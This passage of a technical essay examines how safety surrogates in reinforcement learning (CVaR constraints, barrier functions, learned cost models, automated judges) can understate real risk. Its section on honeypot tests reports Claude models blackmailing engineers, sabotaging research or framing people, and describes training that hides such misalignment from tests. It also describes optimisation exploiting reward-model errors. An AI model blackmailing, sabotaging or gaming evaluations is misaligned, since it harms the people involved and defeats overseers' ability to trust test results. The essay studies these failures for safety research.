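| Limit from CVaR | 2.2% | 99.8% |

In the second column, the average is still below 100, so the policy satisfies the standard constraint on expected cost. It fails the CVaR constraint, and whether it should fail depends on the harm. If a cost of 5,000 means a much worse injury than a cost of 120, a measure that includes severity is closer to true risk. If any cost above 100 means the same collision, the CVaR constraint rules out a policy that is safe enough. Chow and colleagues similarly recommend VaR when there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, and CVaR when the size of rare losses matters, as in finance.

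Some papers define CVaR as the average cost of episodes at or above VaR. This matches the formula for continuous distributions but can fail when many episodes have the same cost. In the example, VaR is 50 and every shift costs at least 50, so this definition gives the overall average. Even the policy with the 5,000 shift would pass, because its average is 99.9.

### Estimating CVaR from few bad episodes

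The proof concerns the exact CVaR, but engineers have only an estimate. Suppose another robot has a cost of 50 on 97% of shifts and 110 on the other 3%. Its CVaR at 2% is 110, so it should fail. In a test of 50 shifts, the worst 2% is a single shift, so the estimate is the highest cost recorded. The test has a 22% chance of including no shift with a cost of 110, in which case the estimate is 50 and the robot passes.

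The estimate is also too low on average, because it uses whichever ν gives the lowest value on the test data. Geng and Xie warn that a CVaR constraint estimated from samples may not be a safe approximation, and that the exact number of samples needed is unknown.

A guarantee is possible if the cost return cannot exceed a known maximum M and the engineer fixes ν before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded values is likely to be from its true mean. Applied to the excess over ν in N episodes, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

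CVaR_ε(C) ≤ ν + (1/ε) [ average of (Cᵢ − ν)₊ + (M − ν) √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)) ]

Dividing by ε multiplies the sampling error by 50 when ε is 2%. If M is 200, ν is 50 and the confidence level is 95%, the team needs about 33,700 shifts to show that CVaR is at most 100, even if no shift has a cost above 50. That number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for how rare large excesses are. With a sharper argument, about 450 shifts are enough in this best case. Showing with the same confidence that the violation probability is at most 2% takes only 149 shifts without a violation. Tangri and Calliess measured more noise in CVaR constraints than in Cantelli constraints during training, because bad episodes are scarce.

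Some methods fit a distribution to all the data and calculate CVaR from that. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this at every state a robot visits. Their method, D-ATACOM, predicts the mean and spread of future constraint violations, and its main version assumes a normal distribution. For the robot with 3% bad shifts, a normal distribution with the same mean (51.8) and standard deviation (10.2) has a CVaR of about 77 at the 2% level, so the robot would pass even if the team knew the mean and standard deviation exactly. Günster and colleagues also test a model that can represent other distribution shapes.

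D-ATACOM's threshold also changes during training. The algorithm lowers it when observed costs are above budget and raises it when they are below. This can steer costs towards the budget, but the proof holds only for a fixed limit ℓ.

### CVaR over steps and states

The proof also assumes that C is the cost of a whole episode. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis et al., 2025) instead applies CVaR to the occupancy measure. This amounts to picking steps at random, with later steps less likely, and averaging the cost over the worst fraction of picks. The aim is for the agent to avoid individual bad steps, including late ones, which a total over the episode can average away. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that replace the (C − ν)₊/ε term in the CVaR formula with other functions.

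A policy can meet a limit on its worst steps and still exceed the episode limit in every episode. An eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds, and 2% of them is 576. Suppose the warehouse robot records a cost of 1 in 576 seconds of every shift and zero otherwise. Without discounting, its CVaR over the worst 2% of seconds is 1, which meets a per-second limit of 1. But the total cost of every shift is 576, above the limit of 100.

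The guarantee holds again if the per-second limit is small enough. Replacing values with their group averages never increases CVaR, because (x − ν)₊ is convex in x. The CVaR of a shift's average cost per second is therefore no greater than the CVaR over individual seconds. If the CVaR over seconds is at most 100/28,800, or about 0.0035, the CVaR of total cost over shifts is at most 100, and the violation probability is at most 2%. But this limit is very strict. A robot that records a cost of 1 during each of 50 seconds in every shift always has a total cost of 50, yet its CVaR over seconds is about 0.087, which is 25 times the limit.

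Lee and colleagues limit the CVaR of velocity at individual steps in their speed-control tasks, so the constraint bounds the share of time the agent moves too fast rather than the share of episodes with a violation. In their navigation tasks, each step is scored 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If a fraction p of steps are unsafe and p is below ε, the CVaR over steps is p/ε. The constraint then limits the average number of unsafe steps, like an ordinary expected-cost constraint with a tighter budget.

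All four navigation agents had zero cost at the end of training, whereas agents trained without constraints averaged 38 to 207. In three tasks the safer agents earned less reward, in one case 2.6 instead of 24.3. Lee and colleagues conclude that their method "can strictly prevent any constraint violations". However, each zero is an average over ten episodes. Even if those episodes were independent, ten without a violation would be consistent with a violation probability of up to 26% per episode, at 95% confidence.

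Applying CVaR to states can hide risk in the opposite way. A state's value is the average return of all the episodes that start there, so taking CVaR over state values leaves out bad luck within an episode. If every shift starts in the same state, there is only one value, and its CVaR is just the average return. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove that a CVaR constraint on whole-episode returns is at least as strict as one on the values of starting states. They use the whole-episode version in CPPO, a baseline in Tangri and Calliess's experiments. But CPPO as first published constrains low reward rather than a separate safety cost, and it resets the threshold during training according to the current policy's returns. It therefore gives no guarantee for a fixed cost limit.

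### CVaR applied stage by stage

Lee and colleagues also mention an approach that evaluates risk at each decision stage and works backwards. With two stages, a robot's designer would first calculate the CVaR of the shift's total cost given each possible morning, then take the CVaR of those results over mornings.

Suppose 1% of mornings are so crowded that the shift is certain to cost 101. After any other morning, the shift costs 101 with probability 1.9% and nothing otherwise. At the 2% level, the CVaR is 101 after a crowded morning and 0.95 × 101, or about 96, after any other. The worst 2% of mornings are the crowded 1% and another 1% of ordinary ones, and averaging the CVaR over these mornings gives about 98.5. This is below the limit of 100, but the probability of exceeding the limit is 1% + 0.99 × 1.9%, or about 2.9%.

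In general, keeping a two-stage CVaR below ℓ guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or nearly 2ε. This is because at most a fraction ε of mornings can have a CVaR above ℓ, and after any other morning, the violation probability is at most ε. With m stages, the bound rises to 1 − (1 − ε)^m.

Evaluating risk by stages can also be far too cautious, because it adds up the worst outcomes of every stage. If each hour of a ten-hour shift independently has a 2% chance of a loss of 20, the stage-by-stage CVaR is 200. A total loss above 100 requires losses in at least six hours, which happens about once in 80 million shifts.

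### CVaR barrier functions

A robot moving through a crowd needs to choose a safe action many times a second, so per-step constraints are hard to avoid. In *DiffCVaR*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) derive a guarantee for the whole episode by dividing a risk budget over time and obstacles.

Their method uses a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe. For each obstacle, h is the squared distance from the robot's centre to the obstacle's, minus the square of their combined radii. The robot must choose its movement so that

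H = dh/dt + α₀h ≥ 0

where α₀ is a positive constant. Far from an obstacle, h is large and the robot may approach quickly. At the point of contact, h is zero and the robot may not get any closer. If the condition holds throughout, a robot that starts safe stays safe.

Since people can turn suddenly, H is random. Wang and colleagues model each obstacle's motion as a mixture of three normal distributions, one each for going forward, veering left and veering right. Low values of H are dangerous, so Wang and colleagues require the average of the lowest fraction β of its values to be at least zero, which ensures that H is negative with probability at most β. If H has a normal distribution, its mean must be at least k standard deviations above zero, where k depends only on β and is about 2.4 for β = 2%.

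A reinforcement-learning policy proposes a movement and sets a risk level and an extra safety margin for each obstacle. A solver then finds the movement closest to the proposal that meets the constraints. If the risk levels of all obstacles add up to at most β at every step, the probability of staying safe for m steps is at least (1 − β)^m. To keep the total risk below a target ε, the designer needs

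β ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/m)

In the main experiment, the robot made ten decisions a second and successful runs lasted 6.9 seconds on average, or 69 steps. A 2% target would require β to be at most about 0.03% per step. The experiments differed from the theorem's conditions in several ways:

| Condition of the theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The per-step budget is small enough for the target | Budget of 50% per step |
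| The budget covers every obstacle | Only the nearest three of 20 obstacles enter the solver |
| The solver meets the constraints at every step | Slack variables relax them when no movement qualifies |
| The model of obstacle motion is correct | The simulator supplies the model's parameters |
| The risk bound at each decision also holds until the next one | Assumed for steps of 0.1 seconds |

Wang and colleagues also prove a tighter guarantee that uses the shape of the normal distribution. If the three obstacles share the 50% budget equally, it lowers the bound on risk per step to about 20%. Over 69 steps, that still guarantees only about a one-in-five-million chance of a safe run. In 500 test episodes, the robot reached its goal 97.0% of the time and collided 2.6% of the time, so the guarantee explains almost none of the robot's safety.

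The comparisons do show that the trained system works well in simulation. BarrierNet, a similar method that treats obstacle motion as predictable, collided in 16.2% of episodes, and a CVaR barrier with a fixed risk level collided in 45.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to crowded situations in which no movement satisfies the constraints. In a separate experiment, much of the improvement depended on learning the margin, which is how much extra distance to keep. The collision rate was 14.4% when the risk levels and margin were both fixed, 14.0% when the policy adapted only the risk levels, 7.6% when it adapted only the margin, and 2.6% when it adapted both.

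The collision rate rose to 7.8% with 30 obstacles and to 3.2% with larger ones. These tests changed the number or size of the obstacles but still gave the robot the parameters of the motion model. To test the assumption that the robot knows these parameters, the experimenters would have to give it a wrong or estimated model.

### SteinGate's certificate

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, avoid estimating the tail directly. They choose a *safe reference*, a distribution of costs they would accept, and measure how far the current policy's costs depart from it. They first divide each cost return by the limit and cap the result at 1:

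C̃ = min(C/ℓ, 1)

The reference specifies how many episodes should have zero cost, how many may reach the limit, and how the rest should be distributed in between. With a risk function h that rises from low to high costs and stays between 0 and 1, their certificate is

E[h(C̃)] ≤ E_ref[h(C̃)] + λ × discrepancy

The first term on the right is the risk under the reference. The discrepancy is the shortfall in zero-cost episodes, plus the excess of episodes at the limit, plus a measure of how badly the remaining costs fit the reference. Because h never decreases, dividing the right-hand side by h(1) gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching ℓ. Capping the cost makes shifts with costs of 120 and 5,000 count the same, so the certificate does not reflect severity, which is what distinguishes CVaR from a violation probability.

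For the costs in between, they use a *Stein discrepancy*. If p is the reference density and f a suitable smooth function, the expression

f′(c) + f(c) × (log p)′(c)

averages exactly zero when costs come from p. The discrepancy is the largest average that any f in a chosen class produces on the policy's costs. Computing it takes only sampled costs and the slope of log p, with no need to fit a model to rare events.

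The inequality holds if λ is at least 1 and at least as large as a constant that depends on the reference. During training, SteinGate compares the right-hand side with a risk budget. If the right-hand side is within budget, the next update optimizes reward. Otherwise, it only reduces cost.

The inequality is proved for the exact discrepancy, but each update in the main experiments estimated it from only 16 or 40 episodes. Chemingui and colleagues prove a limit on the sampling error, assuming independent episodes and a bounded discrepancy formula. At 95% confidence, with λ = 1, the part of this limit that comes from counting episodes at the two ends is 0.77 for 16 episodes and 0.49 for 40. The risk is between 0 and 1, so a certificate with that margin added would give very little information. Their estimator also uses the square of the Stein discrepancy, whereas the inequality uses the discrepancy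 itself. When the discrepancy is 0.1, its square is only 0.01, which makes the certificate too low.

SteinGate bypasses the bound when a batch has almost no violations and its average risk is below the reference risk. An "empirical guard" then replaces the certificate with that average. A policy that violates the limit in 3% of episodes has a 61% chance of producing 16 episodes without a violation, so the guard brings back the problem of too few bad episodes.

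A further theorem guarantees that the next policy also stays within the risk budget if λ is large enough relative to the size of the update. The required λ is inversely proportional to a cautious lower estimate of the discrepancy. This estimate is usually zero when the policy matches the safe reference, which is the case where one would most expect a guarantee. No finite λ is then enough unless the policy stays the same.

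In four simulated navigation tasks, SteinGate kept between 98.7% and 99.8% of episodes within the cost limit over the last fifth of training. CPO, which constrains average cost, kept between 26% and 78% within the limit. EVO, which models extreme costs explicitly, was about as safe as SteinGate, but in two of the tasks SteinGate earned roughly three to four times as much reward in the episodes that stayed within the limit.

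These results support the switching rule as a training method, but they do not test the certificate. Testing it would require comparing the certificate's value at each update with the risk measured in many fresh episodes from the same policy. Chemingui and colleagues also found that training remained safe in one task with only 8 episodes per update. At that batch size, the proven sampling margin is greater than 1, so the guarantee cannot explain why training remained safe.

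## What optimisation does to a surrogate

A gap measured on one policy applies only to that policy, and training changes the policy. Optimisation selects for policies with good surrogate values. A policy can have a good value because it is safe or because the surrogate underestimates its risk, so the surrogate's error tends to favour the final policy more than a typical one. Training can also lead the policy into states where nobody has compared the surrogate with actual harm.

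### Choosing the best of many policies

Suppose a company has 100 candidate policies for its warehouse robot, and each exceeds the cost limit on 2% of shifts. The team tests each policy on 200 independent shifts and keeps the one with the fewest violations. Any given policy has a 1.8% chance of finishing with no violations, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 83%. If the team had chosen a policy before testing, 200 shifts without a violation would let it conclude with 95% confidence that the policy's violation probability is below 1.5%. If it applies the same calculation to the policy it selected from the test results, it will reach that conclusion 83% of the time, even though the true probability is 2%.

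Testing the winner on another 200 shifts would expose the mistake, because the winner would produce four violations on average. The team could instead calculate a limit that holds for all 100 policies at once, by dividing the 5% chance of error among them. Having no violations would then show only that a policy's violation probability is below 3.7%.

Selection finds better policies when the candidates' true average costs differ. Suppose these costs are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the test adds random error with the same standard deviation. The table shows what to expect from the policy with the lowest measured cost.

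| Number of candidates | Measured average cost of the winner | True average cost of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 22.8 | 36.4 |

The winner gets safer as the search widens, but the gap also grows, from zero to about 9 and then about 14.

New shifts do not help if the error is in the cost function itself. Before training, the robot might rarely pass anyone at full speed 2.1 metres away, just beyond the range in which it records a cost, so missing these passes would hardly affect the gap. Training the robot to deliver quickly at low cost rewards full-speed passes at that distance, and the cost function will record zero for each one, however many new shifts the team runs.

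### When a small average error permits a large loss

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study this problem for systems that learn their reward from data. Their results also cover a learned cost, since a cost is a negative reward. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned one, and D the distribution of states and actions in the training data. The learned reward passes if its average error is small:

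E_D[ |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| ] / (range of R) ≤ ε

An optimiser then finds a policy optimal for R̂. The policy's *regret* is the share of the achievable return it gives up, from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. Fluri and colleagues call D safe if every learned reward that passes leads to regret below a chosen limit L.

D is unsafe whenever some bad policy, with a regret of at least L, visits only states and actions whose total probability in the data is below ε. A learned reward could equal the true one everywhere except along the bad policy's path, where it gives the maximum. Its average error would be below ε, because the data rarely include that path. But the bad policy would receive the maximum learned reward at every step, so no policy would score higher.

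The paper's example is a chatbot that should refuse requests for help with building a bomb. It could comply in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji replacing every space. Suppose harmful answers in one such style make up one in 10,000 of the training examples. Misjudging all of them as badly as possible adds only 0.0001 to the average error, yet the optimised chatbot may answer in that style every time. If the tolerance ε is 1% and there are more than 100 harmful styles that do not overlap, no choice of training data is safe, because harmful answers in at least one style must make up less than 1% of the data.

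A guarantee returns if the data cover everything and the average error is small enough. An average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/D(s, a), relative to the range of R, at a single state and action, so the rarest pair determines the requirement. Fluri and colleagues prove that D is safe if

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of returns / range of R) × min D(s, a) × L

and that this condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. With a million equally common state–action pairs and a regret limit of 10%, the average error would have to be less than one ten-millionth of the reward range. They also derive an exact test for whether D is safe, a set of linear inequalities, but writing these down requires the true reward.

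Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. With full coverage and a small enough error, the penalised policy is guaranteed to beat the reference policy. But Fluri and colleagues prove that the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty does not make the data safe if, for every prompt, some bad answer is sufficiently unlikely under the reference policy. The penalty for always giving an answer of probability q is λ ln(1/q), where λ is the penalty's weight. For a one-in-a-billion answer, this is only about 21λ. If the reward model overrates that answer by 25λ relative to all others, the optimal policy gives it about 99% of the time, and the training data would almost never reveal the error.

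These worst-case theorems show that a harmful reward model could pass the test, but not how often training produces one. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case and call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The theorems do show that a low average error before optimisation does not guarantee low regret after it.

### How far one update can be trusted

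Like Canary, many algorithms limit how much the policy changes in one update, because they predict the update's effect from the states that the old policy visited. The prediction starts from an exact formula, the performance-difference identity. Let A(s, a) be the extra future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. Then

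J(new) − J(old) = E_new[ Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where J is expected cost and the average is over episodes of the new policy. The prediction error comes from averaging over the old policy's states instead.

A language model makes the size of the error easy to work out. Suppose it writes T tokens (words or pieces of words) without discounting and then receives one score between 0 and 1. At every point in the text, the new policy's choice of token differs from the old policy's with probability at most β. By the time they reach token t, the two texts have diverged with probability at most (t − 1)β. Changing the policy at one token can shift the expected score by at most β in either direction, so using the old policy's texts can misstate that shift by at most 2(t − 1)β². Adding this up over all tokens gives

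error ≤ T(T − 1)β²

If β is 0.1%, the error is at most about 0.01 for an answer of 100 tokens. For 1,000 tokens the bound rises to about 1, which is useless because the score cannot exceed 1. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound of this type, in which the length T plays a role similar to 1/(1 − γ) in discounted problems. The error comes from ignoring how a changed token alters the probabilities of all later tokens. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a missing factor for those tokens.

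*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the bound's growth from T² to T^1.5 or T. The new bounds still depend on the largest change at any single token, and the usual practice of clipping each token's update separately does not control that change. The paper proposes discarding every sequence in which the change exceeds a limit. The two policies can differ even before an update, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities.

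Large updates also destabilise training in practice. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, trained language models on mathematics problems with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than usual. GRPO, a standard algorithm, collapsed under these settings. Their version, which drops the samples most likely to cause abrupt changes, stayed stable while rejecting fewer than 8% of tokens. But even a tight limit on each update only restricts the distance from the latest policy, so a thousand small updates can still move the policy far from the one on which engineers measured the gap.

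The same identity applies when a robot trains with help that it may later lose. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a recovery controller takes over whenever a simulated walking robot leaves a safe region, such as when it tilts too far. The robot's expected return without the controller differs from its return with the controller by at most

2rw/(1 − γ)²

where r is the largest possible reward per step and w is the discounted share of time that the robot would spend outside the region on its own. This bound is informative only if w is below 1 − γ, or 1% for a discount factor of 0.99. Training never reveals w, because the controller always steps in. The bound also concerns reward rather than falls, and Daneshmand and colleagues assume that the controller stays on in deployment.

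### A threshold for safety is not a scale of safety

One way to avoid selection effects is to prove that every policy the optimiser could choose is safe. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for an agent that has learned one task safely and must learn another without becoming unsafe on the first. A designer labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. The agent always takes its most probable action, so safety is a yes-or-no property, with no gradient for an optimiser to follow. The paper therefore uses a surrogate, the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions.

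If a state has M safe actions and their total probability is above M/(1 + M), an agent that takes its most probable action is certain to take a safe one. This is because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(1 + M), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. Below the threshold, the surrogate can rise while the policy becomes unsafe. The first three rows of the table are Anisimov and colleagues' example, with two safe actions, one unsafe action and a threshold of 2/3. The fourth row adds a case just above the threshold.

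| Safe action 1 | Safe action 2 | Unsafe action | Surrogate | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | safe |
| 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | unsafe |
| 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 | safe |
| 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.67 | safe |

Between the first and second rows, the total probability of the safe actions rises, but the leading safe action loses enough probability for the unsafe one to overtake it. In this example, a surrogate below 1/2 means that the agent takes the unsafe action, while for values between 1/2 and 2/3 the agent's action could be safe or unsafe. An engineer could therefore report an improvement from 0.60 to 0.61 as progress on safety when the agent has switched from a safe action to the unsafe one.

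The guarantee also depends on how the agent chooses actions in use. If it sampled actions according to their probabilities, the surrogate would equal the probability of a safe action, and a higher value would always be better. But a policy just above the threshold would then take the unsafe action almost a third of the time.

SafeAdapt computes a box around the original policy's parameters within which the surrogate provably stays above the threshold in every state that has an unsafe action. After each update on the new task, it moves any parameter that has left the box back to the edge. The proof covers the whole box, so the guarantee holds however hard the optimiser searches inside it.

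Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on small grid worlds, with ten random seeds each. In Frozen Lake, where the agent must avoid holes in the ice, all the retrained agents learned the second task perfectly. The SafeAdapt agents still completed every episode of the first task safely, compared with 10% for unrestricted training and 60% for a method that only penalises changes to important parameters. In the other grid world, all three methods kept every episode of the first task safe, although the two without a guarantee still chose unsafe actions in some states. The proof guarantees safety only on the first task, and it requires a finite set of states, correct labels for all of them and a policy that starts above the threshold.

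### Language models trained under a learned cost

Developers of language models rarely have a complete list of unsafe actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's judgements of which answers are more helpful. Some also train a cost model on judgements of which answers are more harmful, and then maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero.

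Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show how this constraint can hide unsafe answers. In their cost model, a positive cost means that an answer is unsafe. If one prompt gets an answer with a cost of −10 and another gets an answer with a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model satisfies the constraint, although half its answers are unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". Markov's inequality can't bound the share of unsafe answers here, because it requires costs that are never negative. The name *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) can mislead on this point, since the paper states that its objective "enforces safety in expectation (not per-sample)".

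Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, penalises the average of max(C, 0) instead, so very safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones. The penalty's weight never decreases during training. If this average reached zero, no answer would have a positive cost. If it were small but positive, many answers could still have costs just above zero.

The table compares RePO with SafeRLHF, which constrains the average learned cost, and SACPO, which trains directly on preferences without reinforcement learning. It shows the share of answers that the cost model and GPT-4 classified as safe.

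| Model | Training | Average learned cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | 20 |
| Alpaca-7B | SafeRLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | 39 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | 21 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | 24 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | 20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SafeRLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | 31 |
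| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | 29 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | 23 |

"None" means no safety training of this kind. The Llama model trained with SafeRLHF had an average cost well below zero, but the cost model still rated 23% of its answers unsafe. RePO did better on both measures for both models.

The last column shows that the cost model's safety rating was about 20 points higher than GPT-4's before safety training, and that the gap was larger after every kind of training. Assuming a constant 20-point gap, someone who saw SafeRLHF's 90.6% would have predicted a GPT-4 rating of about 70%, but it was 51%. This is what one would expect if training exploited errors in the cost model, but it isn't proof, because GPT-4 graded a mostly different set of prompts, which may have been harder to improve on, and it makes errors of its own.

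*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) deals with estimation error. Its algorithm trains on one set of prompts and keeps another for a final test. Repeated evaluation on the training prompts leads to overconfidence, so the algorithm widens the safety margin during training. The test computes an upper confidence limit on the average learned cost, and the algorithm returns the model only if that limit is low enough. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The probability of returning a model whose average cost is too high is at most δ, provided that the sample average is normally distributed and that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the test prompts.

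In 30 trials on a small model with δ set to 10%, the method never returned a model that broke the constraint. At 95% confidence, this puts the failure rate below 9.5%, which agrees with the theorem. In one run at each of five increasingly strict cost limits, the method met all five, while SafeRLHF missed the two strictest.

The certificate still concerns the average of a learned score, so it doesn't address safety compensation or errors in the cost model. The training objective also doesn't make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on which of two answers to the same prompt is more harmful, and adding a constant to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well. Peng and colleagues also train their cost model on labels that mark single answers as safe or unsafe, which gives zero a meaning.

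### Training on cases like the test

A behavioural test can lose its value as a surrogate in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these "honeypot" tests, a model could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

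Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. Using answers that also discussed the model's values and ethics reduced it to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data brought it to about 1%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. They consider this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

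A different dataset did better on both. It contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, so the model itself was never tempted. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the honeypot result that had taken about 85 million tokens of test-like data, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit. The released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

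A drop from 22% to 1% can therefore mean very different things depending on how developers achieved it. The audits are also surrogates. Kutasov and colleagues note that theirs cover a finite set of failures. In a report on AI agents that reduced alignment failures in other models, Anthropic describes evaluations such as Petri, its automated auditing tool, as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". Anthropic also did not test whether those improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

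### Measuring the gap again

After training, engineers should freeze the policy and measure the gap again. They need new cases from the conditions their claim will cover, and labels not used in training, because new cases alone would not reveal a risk that the cost function misses.

For the warehouse robot, those labels could come from people who watch video of each shift and mark dangerous passes. Suppose that before training, the recorded cost exceeds its limit on 5% of shifts and reviewers find a dangerous pass on 4%. After training, the cost exceeds its limit on only 0.5% of shifts, but reviewers find dangerous passes on 12 of 400 new shifts, or 3% (95% confidence interval about 1.6% to 5.2%). The surrogate overestimated the danger by one percentage point before training and underestimates it by about 2.5 points afterwards. Subtracting the old one-point gap from the new violation rate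 would give a negative probability.

Held-out tests also give less protection the more often they are used. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a test such as Chittepu and colleagues', a team that submits ten unsafe models has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, even with new test data each time. Audits have the same problem. Kutasov and colleagues recommend tracking results on tests outside the training distribution, but developers who try many training sets and keep the one whose model does best on such a test have started optimising for it. To measure the gap for the model they release, they then need another set of cases that they have not used to make any choice.

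## Correcting an automated judge with human labels

Measuring the gap again after training requires new human labels, which are expensive. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot gives harmful answers might pay people to label 1,000 answers and have a judge, usually another language model, label 10,000 more. The judge's labels are cheap but contain errors. The human labels show how often the judge is wrong, so the company can correct the judge's count.

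### From flagged answers to harmful ones

Let θ be the chatbot's failure rate, the share of its answers that people would label harmful. Two numbers describe the judge. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. The share of all answers that it flags is therefore

q = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

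Suppose the TPR is 90%, the FPR is 2% and 5% of answers are harmful. Out of 10,000 answers, the judge flags 450 of the 500 harmful ones and 190 of the 9,500 harmless ones, so q is 6.4%. The specification error, θ − q, is −1.4 percentage points. If only 1% of answers were harmful, the judge would flag 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones, and for this judge the two kinds of error cancel when one answer in six is harmful.

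Solving for θ gives

θ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Dividing by TPR − FPR multiplies any error in q by only 1.14 for this judge, but would multiply it by 5 for a judge with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%. If the two rates are equal, the judge's flags carry no information about harm.

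### Testing whether a model is safe enough

The company has to estimate TPR and FPR, so the formula alone doesn't tell it whether the chatbot is safe enough. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the formula into a statistical test that allows for this uncertainty:

1. Start from the null hypothesis that the model is unsafe, θ ≥ α, where α is the tolerance. The model passes only if the data would be unlikely under this hypothesis, so too little data counts against it.
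2. Run the judge on the human-labelled answers and estimate its TPR and FPR.
3. Convert the tolerance into a flagged rate: α′ = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).
4. Subtract a margin for sampling error to get the threshold c.
5. Run the judge on the large set, and certify the model if the flagged rate is below c.

The threshold in step 4 is

c = α′ − z √( α′(1 − α′)/N + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ )

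Here N is the number of judge labels, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers in the human-labelled set, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The three terms under the root come from sampling error in the flagged rate, the TPR and the FPR.

Suppose the tolerance is 5%, people labelled 50 of the 1,000 answers harmful, and the judge flagged 45 of those and 19 of the other 950. The converted tolerance α′ is 6.4%. The three terms are 6.0, 4.5 and 18.6 millionths, so the margin is 0.89 percentage points and the flagged rate must be below about 5.5%. The inversion formula converts that limit to a failure rate of about 4.0%.

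If the company used only the 1,000 human labels, the standard test would require a harmful share below

0.05 − 1.645 √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000)

or about 3.9%. The 10,000 judge labels have therefore moved the pass mark by about a tenth of a point. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would pass either test about 94% of the time.

The judge adds so little because the company doesn't know the judge's FPR well. Nineteen false flags in 950 answers are consistent with an FPR from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Nearly all answers are harmless, so a one-point error in the FPR shifts the expected flagged rate by 0.95 points, while the same error in the TPR shifts it by only 0.05. Uncertainty about the FPR accounts for 64% of the variance. Even an unlimited number of judge labels would raise the pass mark only to 4.1%.

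Feng and colleagues describe their control of false certification as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem limits the probability of a false certificate to 5% plus an error term. This term has an unspecified constant and shrinks with the square roots of N, n₁ and n₀. With 50 harmful examples, 1/√50 is 0.14, so the theorem alone does not show that the probability is close to 5%.

### Prediction-powered inference

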